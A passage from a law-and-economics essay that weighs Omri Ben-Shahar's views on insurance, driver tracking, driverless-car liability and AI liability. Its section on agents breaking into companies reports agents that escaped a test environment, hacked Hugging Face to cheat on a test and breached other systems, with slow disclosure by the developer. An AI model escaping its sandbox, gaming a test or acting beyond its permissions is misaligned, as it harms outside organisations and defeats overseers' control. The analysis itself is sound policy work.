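These conditions are hard to keep in place politically. Ben-Shahar and Logue recount in a Cato Institute article that Congress voted in 2012 to phase out many federal flood subsidies, when the programme's deficit was about $24 billion. Some homeowners reportedly faced premiums ten times as high. In 2014 Congress restored nearly all the subsidies, and Maxine Waters, who had co-written the 2012 act, voted for the reversal. They blame politicians for the reversal, but it is also a problem for their own proposal. When the law requires people to buy insurance, as it does for many mortgaged homes in flood zones, they have good reason to demand that politicians keep premiums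 low.

### Tracking drivers

Private motorists used to be hard for insurers to regulate, because monitoring each one cost more than it was worth. Tracking has made monitoring cheap. Under usage-based insurance, a device in the car or a phone app records how the customer drives, and the insurer adjusts the premium accordingly. The American insurer Progressive launched its tracker, Snapshot, in 2008. Progressive found that people who braked hard more than eight times in 500 miles were 73% more likely to have an accident.

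In *Exploring the Resistance to Data Technology*, a 2023 draft article, Ben-Shahar gives three reasons why tracked drivers improve. Bad driving costs them money, the device shows them their mistakes, and people behave better when they know someone is watching. A Swedish experiment he cites suggests the money matters most. Tracked drivers who lost money whenever they broke the speed limit cut their violations by 64%, compared with 15% for tracked drivers who faced no penalty.

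Ben-Shahar estimates that tracking reduces fatal accidents by about 30%. In the draft of his book, he applies that figure to the about 40,000 people who die on American roads each year and concludes that tracking every car would save 12,000 lives a year. He relies mainly on three studies, each of which measured something different.

Tracking reached different states at different times. In *The Impacts of Telematics on Competition and Consumer Behavior in Insurance*, Reimers and Shiller (2019) compared the change in fatal accidents in states where tracking had arrived with the change in states where it had not, and found a "meaningful impact". In an earlier version, *Welfare Implications of Proprietary Data Collection* (2018), they replicated their main findings using state regulations to predict when tracking would arrive. This helps address the possibility that insurers had favoured states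 where the roads were already getting safer.

Ben-Shahar reports that 9% of drivers enrolled and fatal accidents fell by 4.61%. If those drivers had previously caused 9% of fatal accidents, and the number caused by other drivers did not change, they must have cut their own fatal accidents by 51% (4.61 divided by 9). Ben-Shahar admits that the first assumption is false, because careful drivers have the most to gain from enrolling, and he infers that the benefit to society would be even greater.

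I would draw the opposite lesson.

If the 9% had been responsible for only 6% of fatal accidents, they would have had to cut their fatal accidents by 77%, which is hard to believe of people who already drove carefully. The calculation is also very sensitive to error. If fatal accidents had really fallen by 2.61% instead of 4.61%, the 51% would drop to 29%.

Jin and Vasserman (2019), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, had better data on individuals. An American insurer gave them records of more than a million drivers, only some of whom were tracked, though Ben-Shahar describes all of them as enrolled. The insurer offered tracking only to new customers, for up to six months. Jin and Vasserman compared each volunteer's claim rate during tracking with their rate afterwards, and used untracked drivers to allow for other changes. They found that volunteers were 30% safer while they were tracked.

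Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, but that does not explain the result, because the study compared each driver across two periods. However, it measured claims, and most claims do not involve a death. The volunteers also drove less safely once tracking stopped, so a lasting benefit would probably require permanent tracking. The programme lasted six months, so the study cannot show whether people would still drive carefully after five years of tracking.

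Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017), in *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking*, studied driving behaviour. Ben-Shahar reports that, in the version published in 2019, participants reduced their hard braking by 21% within a couple of months. To estimate the effect on deaths, he uses an OECD rule of thumb, which he gives as up to 20% fewer deaths for 5% less speeding. He argues that if half the reduction in hard braking came from lower speeds, deaths would fall by roughly 30%.

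This step does not work, because the OECD's rule is about average speed. Braking hard 21% less often does not mean driving 10% slower, such as at 63 miles an hour instead of 70. The braking data suggest that people drove more safely, but they cannot be used to estimate how many lives were saved.

Ben-Shahar also expects tracked drivers to drive less, and cites forecasts of an 8% to 10% reduction. Those forecasts were for insurance priced by the mile. Jin and Vasserman report that Soleymanian and colleagues found no reduction in how much people drove.

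The 30% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much volunteers' claims fall during tracking. The figure of 12,000 lives saved also requires assuming that deaths fall as much as claims, that the effect lasts, and that people forced into tracking respond as volunteers do. The last assumption is doubtful for some of the most dangerous drivers, because a discount has little influence on someone who is drunk and uninsured drivers have no premium to discount. On the other hand, bad drivers have more room to improve.

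### A ban in California and a proposed mandate

Ben-Shahar wants the law to require tracking in every car, "just like seatbelts and airbags". California, by contrast, limits what insurers can track. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, insurers must base premiums on a driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of experience, along with some optional factors. Since 2009 they have been allowed to use a device to count miles, but not to record how someone drives. California was the only state with such a ban when Ben-Shahar published his article in 2023. The state's insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, said in 2019 that he was receptive to changing it, but promised in 2022 that "we won't bend".

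A mandate would remove one of Ben-Shahar's defences of tracking, that nobody has to accept it. A fair calculation would then have to include the cost to people who dislike being tracked, which Jin and Vasserman estimate at $93 for the average driver. The programme lasted up to six months, so if each of America's roughly 235 million licensed drivers bore that cost twice a year, the total would be about $44 billion. The Department of Transportation values preventing a death at around $13 million, so tracking would have to save about 3,400 lives a year to justify the cost, or fewer if it also prevented injuries. That is little more than a quarter of Ben-Shahar's figure. His case can hold even if that figure is much too high, although someone like Anita Allen would object to pricing privacy at $93 in the first place.

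Compulsory tracking would also help his proposal for a central data bank. Jin and Vasserman simulated a rule that forced the insurer to share its tracking data with competitors, and found that it left consumers worse off. In the simulation, the insurer offered smaller discounts for signing up, so fewer people did. If everyone had to take part, insurers would not need to attract volunteers with discounts.

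The other dispute is about fairness. Many insurers set premiums partly by credit score, education or marital status, and Ben-Shahar reports that people with poor credit pay 122% more than people with the best credit. The Consumer Federation of America (2021) agrees that tracking could "in theory" end the use of such factors, which often hurt poorer drivers. Ben-Shahar is more confident, pointing out that poorer people drive less. He cites a Brookings study which predicted that nearly two-thirds of insured households would save an average of $496 a year if insurers charged by the mile.

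But California already bans the use of credit scores in car insurance and lets insurers charge for verified miles, so these arguments hardly count against its ban on tracking how people drive. In other states, insurers may add tracking while keeping the old factors. Tracking can also create new unfairness. Snapshot measured driving at night and in high-risk areas, which would count against a hospital cleaner on the night shift however well she drove.

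The federation also blamed privacy concerns for the slow spread of tracking, which had reached only 22% of policyholders by 2022. Ben-Shahar calls the federation's evidence thin, because it rested on a news item that quoted one driver in San Diego. Jin and Vasserman's study suggests that the federation was at least partly right. They found two main reasons for low enrolment: people's dislike of monitoring and attractive offers from competing insurers.

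### When nobody is driving

An insurer cannot coach the driver of a driverless car, so the question becomes who should pay when it crashes. Ben-Shahar has written little about this in his scholarly work, and his list of *Published Articles*, which runs to 2023, has no title on driverless cars. But two of his arguments about other subjects are relevant.

In 2012, Ben-Shahar and Logue argued that a manufacturer's liability insurer can police a product much better than the victims' health insurers, who do not know which products their customers buy. They took this as support for strict product liability. The same reasoning would favour making the manufacturer pay for crashes caused by driving software, since these are product accidents, though Ben-Shahar and Logue did not discuss that case.

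The other is in his 2020 review for Jotwell of an article by Omer Pelled. Pelled asks how to divide liability when one party's actions cause harm but several parties profit from them. Under his principle of proportional internalization, each party's share of the liability matches its share of the benefit. If an Uber driver keeps 70% of the fare and Uber takes 30%, the driver should pay 70% of the damages after a crash and Uber 30%.

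Suppose a late-night trip would bring in a $10 fare but cause $12 of expected harm, so it should not be made. A driver who gets 70% of the fare and pays 70% of the damages would refuse the trip, giving up $7 to avoid $8.40 in liability. Uber, with the other 30%, can also prevent the crash by not offering the trip, and would do so because it would give up $3 to avoid $3.60. If Uber had to pay all the damages, the driver would accept the trip, because refusing would cost $7 and save nothing. If the driver had to pay all the damages, the driver would refuse even a worthwhile trip with a $15 fare, because a $10.50 share would not cover $12 of liability.

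The principle works less well when only one party pays for a precaution. If Uber could prevent the same $12 of harm by spending $5 on better software, it would save only $3.60 in liability, so it would not spend the money. The same problem would arise if a robotaxi operator and a software developer shared their revenue but the developer paid for all the testing.

Steven Shavell of Harvard has proposed a rule for driverless cars that avoids this problem. When two of them collide, the party responsible for each car would pay the state the full amount of the loss. If a crash does $100,000 of damage, each party would owe $100,000 and so have a full incentive to prevent the crash, whereas splitting the bill would halve that incentive. Ben-Shahar's spill liability has a similar logic.

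Logue proposes making carmakers liable for crashes involving any of their cars, including cars with human drivers. Abraham, the critic of regulation by insurance, and Robert Rabin of Stanford propose a narrower scheme. Manufacturers of highly automated cars would pay for the injuries those cars cause, without proof of fault. The scheme would begin only after such cars made up a quarter of all registered vehicles.

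The choice matters because badly designed liability could delay safer cars. In a 2024 study, researchers from the robotaxi company Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found two injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. They would have expected about 26 from human drivers over the same distance. Waymo had an interest in the result, and the study was too small to compare deaths, but the gap in injury claims is too large to be due to chance.

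Strict liability would not necessarily hold such cars back, since a manufacturer that paid for every injury would still have few to pay for. The bias against them comes from the harm that human drivers do not pay for. California requires drivers to carry only $30,000 of cover for injuring one person. If a driver with few assets disables a cyclist, the cyclist bears most of the loss, while a large company whose car did the same would have to pay in full. Abraham and Rabin's scheme would leave that difference in place, whereas Logue's would remove it by making the carmaker pay in both cases, which would raise the price of an ordinary car to reflect the danger of a human driver.

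## What his position implies for AI liability

Insurers can now use robotaxis' crash records to set premiums. Most other AI systems lack a comparable record, and Ben-Shahar has written little about who should pay when those systems cause harm. His comments on AI are mostly about its benefits.

In an interview for the University of Chicago Law School's *AI and the Law* (2024), Ben-Shahar worried that regulators who focus mainly on the downsides of AI will slow the adoption of useful tools. He gave the example of bail, where judges have to predict who will flee or commit another crime. He thinks people are very bad at such predictions. An algorithm could identify defendants who pose little risk, so fewer people would wait in jail for trial. Many of those released would belong to racial minorities, so he expects "less crime, more liberty, and less discrimination".

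The article supports him with a study of 50,000 convictions in Virginia, where judges see a computed risk score at sentencing. Low-risk offenders avoided prison more often, and reoffending fell. But Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, who also studied Virginia's scores, found no clear reduction in imprisonment or reoffending. Judges often departed from the score-based recommendations, which limits how much better predictions can help.

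In the draft chapters of his book, Ben-Shahar criticises the EU's AI Act for banning real-time face recognition that relies on photographs scraped from the internet, and for treating even phone-unlocking software as "high risk". He misreads the Act on both points. The Act bans scraping photographs to build face databases and separately bans, with exceptions, real-time identification by police in public places. Its high-risk list expressly excludes software that only confirms a person's identity. Trafficking investigators mostly search stored pictures, which the real-time ban does not cover. His complaint is stronger against the scraping ban, because American investigators have used Clearview AI's scraped database in child exploitation cases.

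Ben-Shahar counts algorithmic discrimination, fake content, political polarisation and meddling by foreign governments among the worst harms from data. He regards these as harms to society that privacy law cannot reach. But he argues that bias is easier to find and remove in software than in people. Amazon once built a recruiting tool that was biased against women because it had learned from human recruiters' past choices, and he asks why anyone would want to go back to those recruiters. One answer is that a biased program used by many employers may reject the same applicant at all of them, whereas a biased recruiter affects only one office.

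Ben-Shahar comes closest to a view on AI liability in one sentence of the drafts, where he accepts that courts could hold platforms liable in tort for "data-based applications that injure users". The publisher promises "a new paradigm for the age of AI" in its summary of his book, but the summary's examples are driver tracking, face matching and health records. He does not appear to have published anything on AI liability in 2025 or 2026, so readers have to infer his position from his other work.

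### A standard of care for each developer

In *Personalizing Negligence Law* (2016), Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat propose using data to fit negligence law's standard of reasonable care to the individual. A driver with slow reflexes would have to leave more distance from the car ahead, and an unusually skilled surgeon would have to meet a higher standard than an average one.

His position would require more of an AI company that can monitor its systems cheaply. A leading developer can use its own model to review millions of records of what its systems did, while a start-up may not be able to. But a company could then reduce its legal duties by never learning to monitor. A court could prevent this by holding the company to the level of monitoring it should have been capable of, given the danger of its product.

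### Agents that break into companies

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that a swarm of its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Its competitor Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four incidents in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that one model accessed a production database and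 another published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets.

Ordinary liability suits these cases better than it suits data breaches, where victims can rarely trace the source. A company hacked by an AI agent can add up its repair costs, and records can show whose agent did it.

But the developer holds the best of those records and might not check them. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents, which dated from January. It later scanned about 481 million and found nothing else as serious. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the Hugging Face hack, according to a Reuters report cited by Porcaro (2026) in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT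 Technology Review report, reports that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May, and that OpenAI disclosed this only after outside researchers found out.

A developer that often escapes detection has too little reason to be careful. Suppose each break-in does $1 million of damage and victims identify the developer one time in four. A break-in then costs the developer $250,000 on average, so it will not spend $400,000 to prevent one. Economists usually recommend multiplying the damages by four when the developer is caught, which brings the average cost back to $1 million. A developer that reports its own break-in should pay slightly less than $1 million, so that reporting costs it less than staying silent would on average.

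Victims may also decide not to sue, as Hugging Face did. A public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in California instead, alleging that the company knew hundreds of its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Ben-Shahar's spill liability would not depend on the victim's willingness to sue, because a public authority would collect the payment.

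### Negligence or strict liability

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale gives a qualified defence of negligence liability for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine to help victims prove their case. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The doctrine seems to cover an agent that hacks a company.

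Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes better account of benefits to outsiders. Suppose a model earns its developer $100 million, brings $150 million of benefits to people who never pay for it, and does $120 million of harm despite reasonable care. Society gains a net $130 million. Under strict liability the developer would have to pay for the harm and would lose $20 million, so it would not release the model. Under negligence it would release the model, because having taken reasonable care, it would not have to pay for the harm.

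Ben-Shahar's work supports both sides of the argument over strict liability for AI. In *Data Pollution* he claimed that firms can sell most of the benefits they create. If that is true of AI, strict liability will rarely keep a worthwhile model off the market. In the book drafts he writes that data technologies benefit society "abundantly, frequently, and dependably", which favours negligence, or strict liability combined with a subsidy.

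Porcaro argues for strict liability by comparing advanced AI to ultrahazardous activities. Courts apply strict liability to work such as blasting, which stays dangerous however careful the contractor is, and Porcaro thinks no developer can fully remove the risk that advanced AI poses to digital infrastructure. American courts usually also require the activity to be uncommon. Chatbot use is common, but very few companies test powerful hacking agents with their safeguards removed, so the argument fits the 2026 incidents better than AI in general.

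When a business uses a developer's model, the law must also decide which of the two is liable for harm. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) analyses this choice for harm from AI systems' false statements. In the paper's economic model, making the business liable can be desirable only if it leads the business to monitor the system, and the best rule may change as the technology develops.

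Anat Lior argued in a 2024 essay that courts can deal with AI harms through existing tort doctrines. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues legal statements on new technology, took a similar view of English law in July 2026, describing a "well-developed flexible common law system", as quoted in Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026). Anthropic, however, has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026).

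The EU has scrapped its proposed AI Liability Directive, as Ashurst's *AI* notes. The directive would have helped claimants obtain evidence and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the harm. The revised Product Liability Directive, one of the laws compared in Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), remains. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects without proof of carelessness. But only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it.

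### Fake political content

Suppose that a week before an election, a million people watch a fabricated video of a candidate confessing to a crime. The candidate may be able to sue for defamation, but the voters cannot. The harm to the election fits Ben-Shahar's idea of data pollution, but it would be as hard to price or tax as the harm in the Cambridge Analytica case.

Technical standards look more promising, and his work on disclosure helps in choosing between them. The AI Act requires those who publish deepfakes to tell viewers that the content is artificial. It also requires developers to put machine-readable marks in their systems' output. If people treat labels as they treat privacy notices, most viewers will ignore them. Platforms can detect a machine-readable mark automatically and hold back the video without relying on viewers' attention. Many deepfakes will still go undetected,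 because people who download an open model can often disable the marking.

### Harm larger than the company

Ben-Shahar would make firms insure against data spills because some could not pay the full damages. Economists call such firms judgment-proof.

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 0.1% risk each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $1 billion a year. A safety programme costing $200 million a year would halve the risk, preventing $500 million of expected harm annually. But the developer can lose only its $50 billion, so under strict liability the programme would save it just $25 million a year. Under negligence, if the programme counted as reasonable care, adopting it would free the developer from liability, but that would save it only $50 million a year. The developer would therefore not pay for the programme under either rule. It also has no financial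 reason to reduce the damage from a possible disaster from $1 trillion to $100 billion, since either amount would bankrupt it.

Compulsory insurance helps only up to the limit of the cover. If the law required $100 billion of cover and premiums matched the risk, the programme would save the developer $50 million in premiums plus the original $25 million, still well short of its $200 million cost. The programme would not pay for itself until the required cover reached $350 billion. By comparison, American nuclear operators, which the law requires to pool their cover, have about $16 billion for an accident.

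Gabriel Weil, whose *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* Ramakrishnan cites, would make developers pay for such risks before a catastrophe happens. Suppose one break-in in 10,000 would become the $1 trillion catastrophe, and the rest would do $1 million of damage each. The developer could pay $50 billion after the catastrophe, leaving $950 billion that victims could not recover. To cover that gap, Weil would have courts add about $95 million in punitive damages to each of the smaller cases. The developer would then have a reason to prevent break-ins while it still had money to lose.

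The 2026 incidents seem to be candidates for this treatment, because they did little damage compared with what a similar failure might do. Porcaro describes the data taken in the OpenAI hacks as "fairly benign", mainly answers to a test. But the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and here they would be 95 times the compensation. Ben-Shahar's spill liability would have much the same result without punitive damages, because the authority would charge for expected harm from the start. Both proposals require someone to estimate the one-in-10,000 probability.

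An agent with no owner is an extreme case of the same problem, because there is nobody to sue. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, argues that corporate liability does not cover such agents and proposes an AI credit system. Requiring insurance from whoever rents out the computers the agents run on would be closer to Ben-Shahar's approach.

### What insurers will cover

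Ben-Shahar would rely on insurers to estimate AI risks, but many have not priced these risks and so cannot give customers a discount for reducing them. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* describes "silent AI", meaning AI liabilities that a traditional policy neither includes nor excludes. For example, if a doctor makes a mistake while using AI, the insurer may have to pay under an ordinary malpractice policy. The article cites a report that puts more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure in this category.

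Some insurers have responded by trying to exclude AI from coverage. Robinson (2026) writes in *The AI Liability Squeeze* that AIG, W.R. Berkley and Great American added major AI exclusions to their core business policies from January 2026. That may be an overstatement. When the *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that the three had asked regulators to approve such exclusions, AIG said it had no plans to use them.

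Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses from faulty chatbots under a policy developed by the start-up Armilla. Chatbot errors are common enough for an insurer to test for them and estimate their cost. A rare catastrophe is much harder to insure, partly because thousands of customers may rely on the same model and claim at once.

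If lawmakers required insurance that no private insurer would sell, they would in effect ban the technology, a ban Ben-Shahar would presumably oppose. A state insurer could sell that insurance, but it would face the same political pressure to keep premiums low that he and Logue found in Florida.

### Caution without a loss record

Ben-Shahar's opposition to precaution is weakest when applied to new and irreversible harms. He mocks sceptics of data technology for fearing that things could go "catastrophically wrong" when "such disasters have not happened before". His complaint is reasonable for driver tracking, where early mistakes would have been small and easy to correct, but poor for a catastrophe from which society could not recover, because insurers could not use the first loss to set better premiums.

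Weighing costs and benefits can itself justify caution. Suppose that delaying a model for a year of testing would cost $10 billion in lost benefits, but would reveal, in time to prevent it, whether the model was going to cause a $5 trillion catastrophe. The delay is worth it if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, since it prevents $50 billion of expected harm, but not if the chance is 0.1%, since it then prevents only $5 billion. Without a record of losses, a regulator has little basis for choosing between these two probabilities.

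Ben-Shahar could support temporary limits on the most powerful AI models without contradicting himself. His main complaint about data precautionism is that it persists after "accumulated experience has reduced the outcome uncertainty". Insurers have tracked drivers for nearly two decades, and hospitals have used electronic records for longer, but a new AI model has no comparable history. He could also insist that regulators count the harm a delay would cause, including any medical advances that would arrive late.

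AI models change faster than experience with them accumulates. According to a Stanford report that Ramakrishnan quotes, AI systems went from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline on one major coding benchmark in a single year. A year of safe use of one model is therefore limited evidence about its successor, whereas hard braking still signals danger much as it did in 2008.

Liability may also slow how quickly experience accumulates. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks that nobody else is well placed to find. He concludes that regulation in advance is urgently needed, with government bodies or neutral experts checking developers' work. Existing state laws add little information. *Media Monitor* reports that California, New York and Illinois require developers to disclose only incidents that cause more than 50 deaths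 or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or that involve deception which materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI probably had no legal duty to report its agents' break-ins.

Aviation offers a way to collect that information. Since 1976 NASA has gathered confidential reports of near misses from pilots, who can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it promptly. A similar system for AI would give insurers and regulators some basis for estimating rare harms. Unlike the consumers in Ben-Shahar's work on disclosure, insurers would have good reason to read the reports, because they would lose money by ignoring them.
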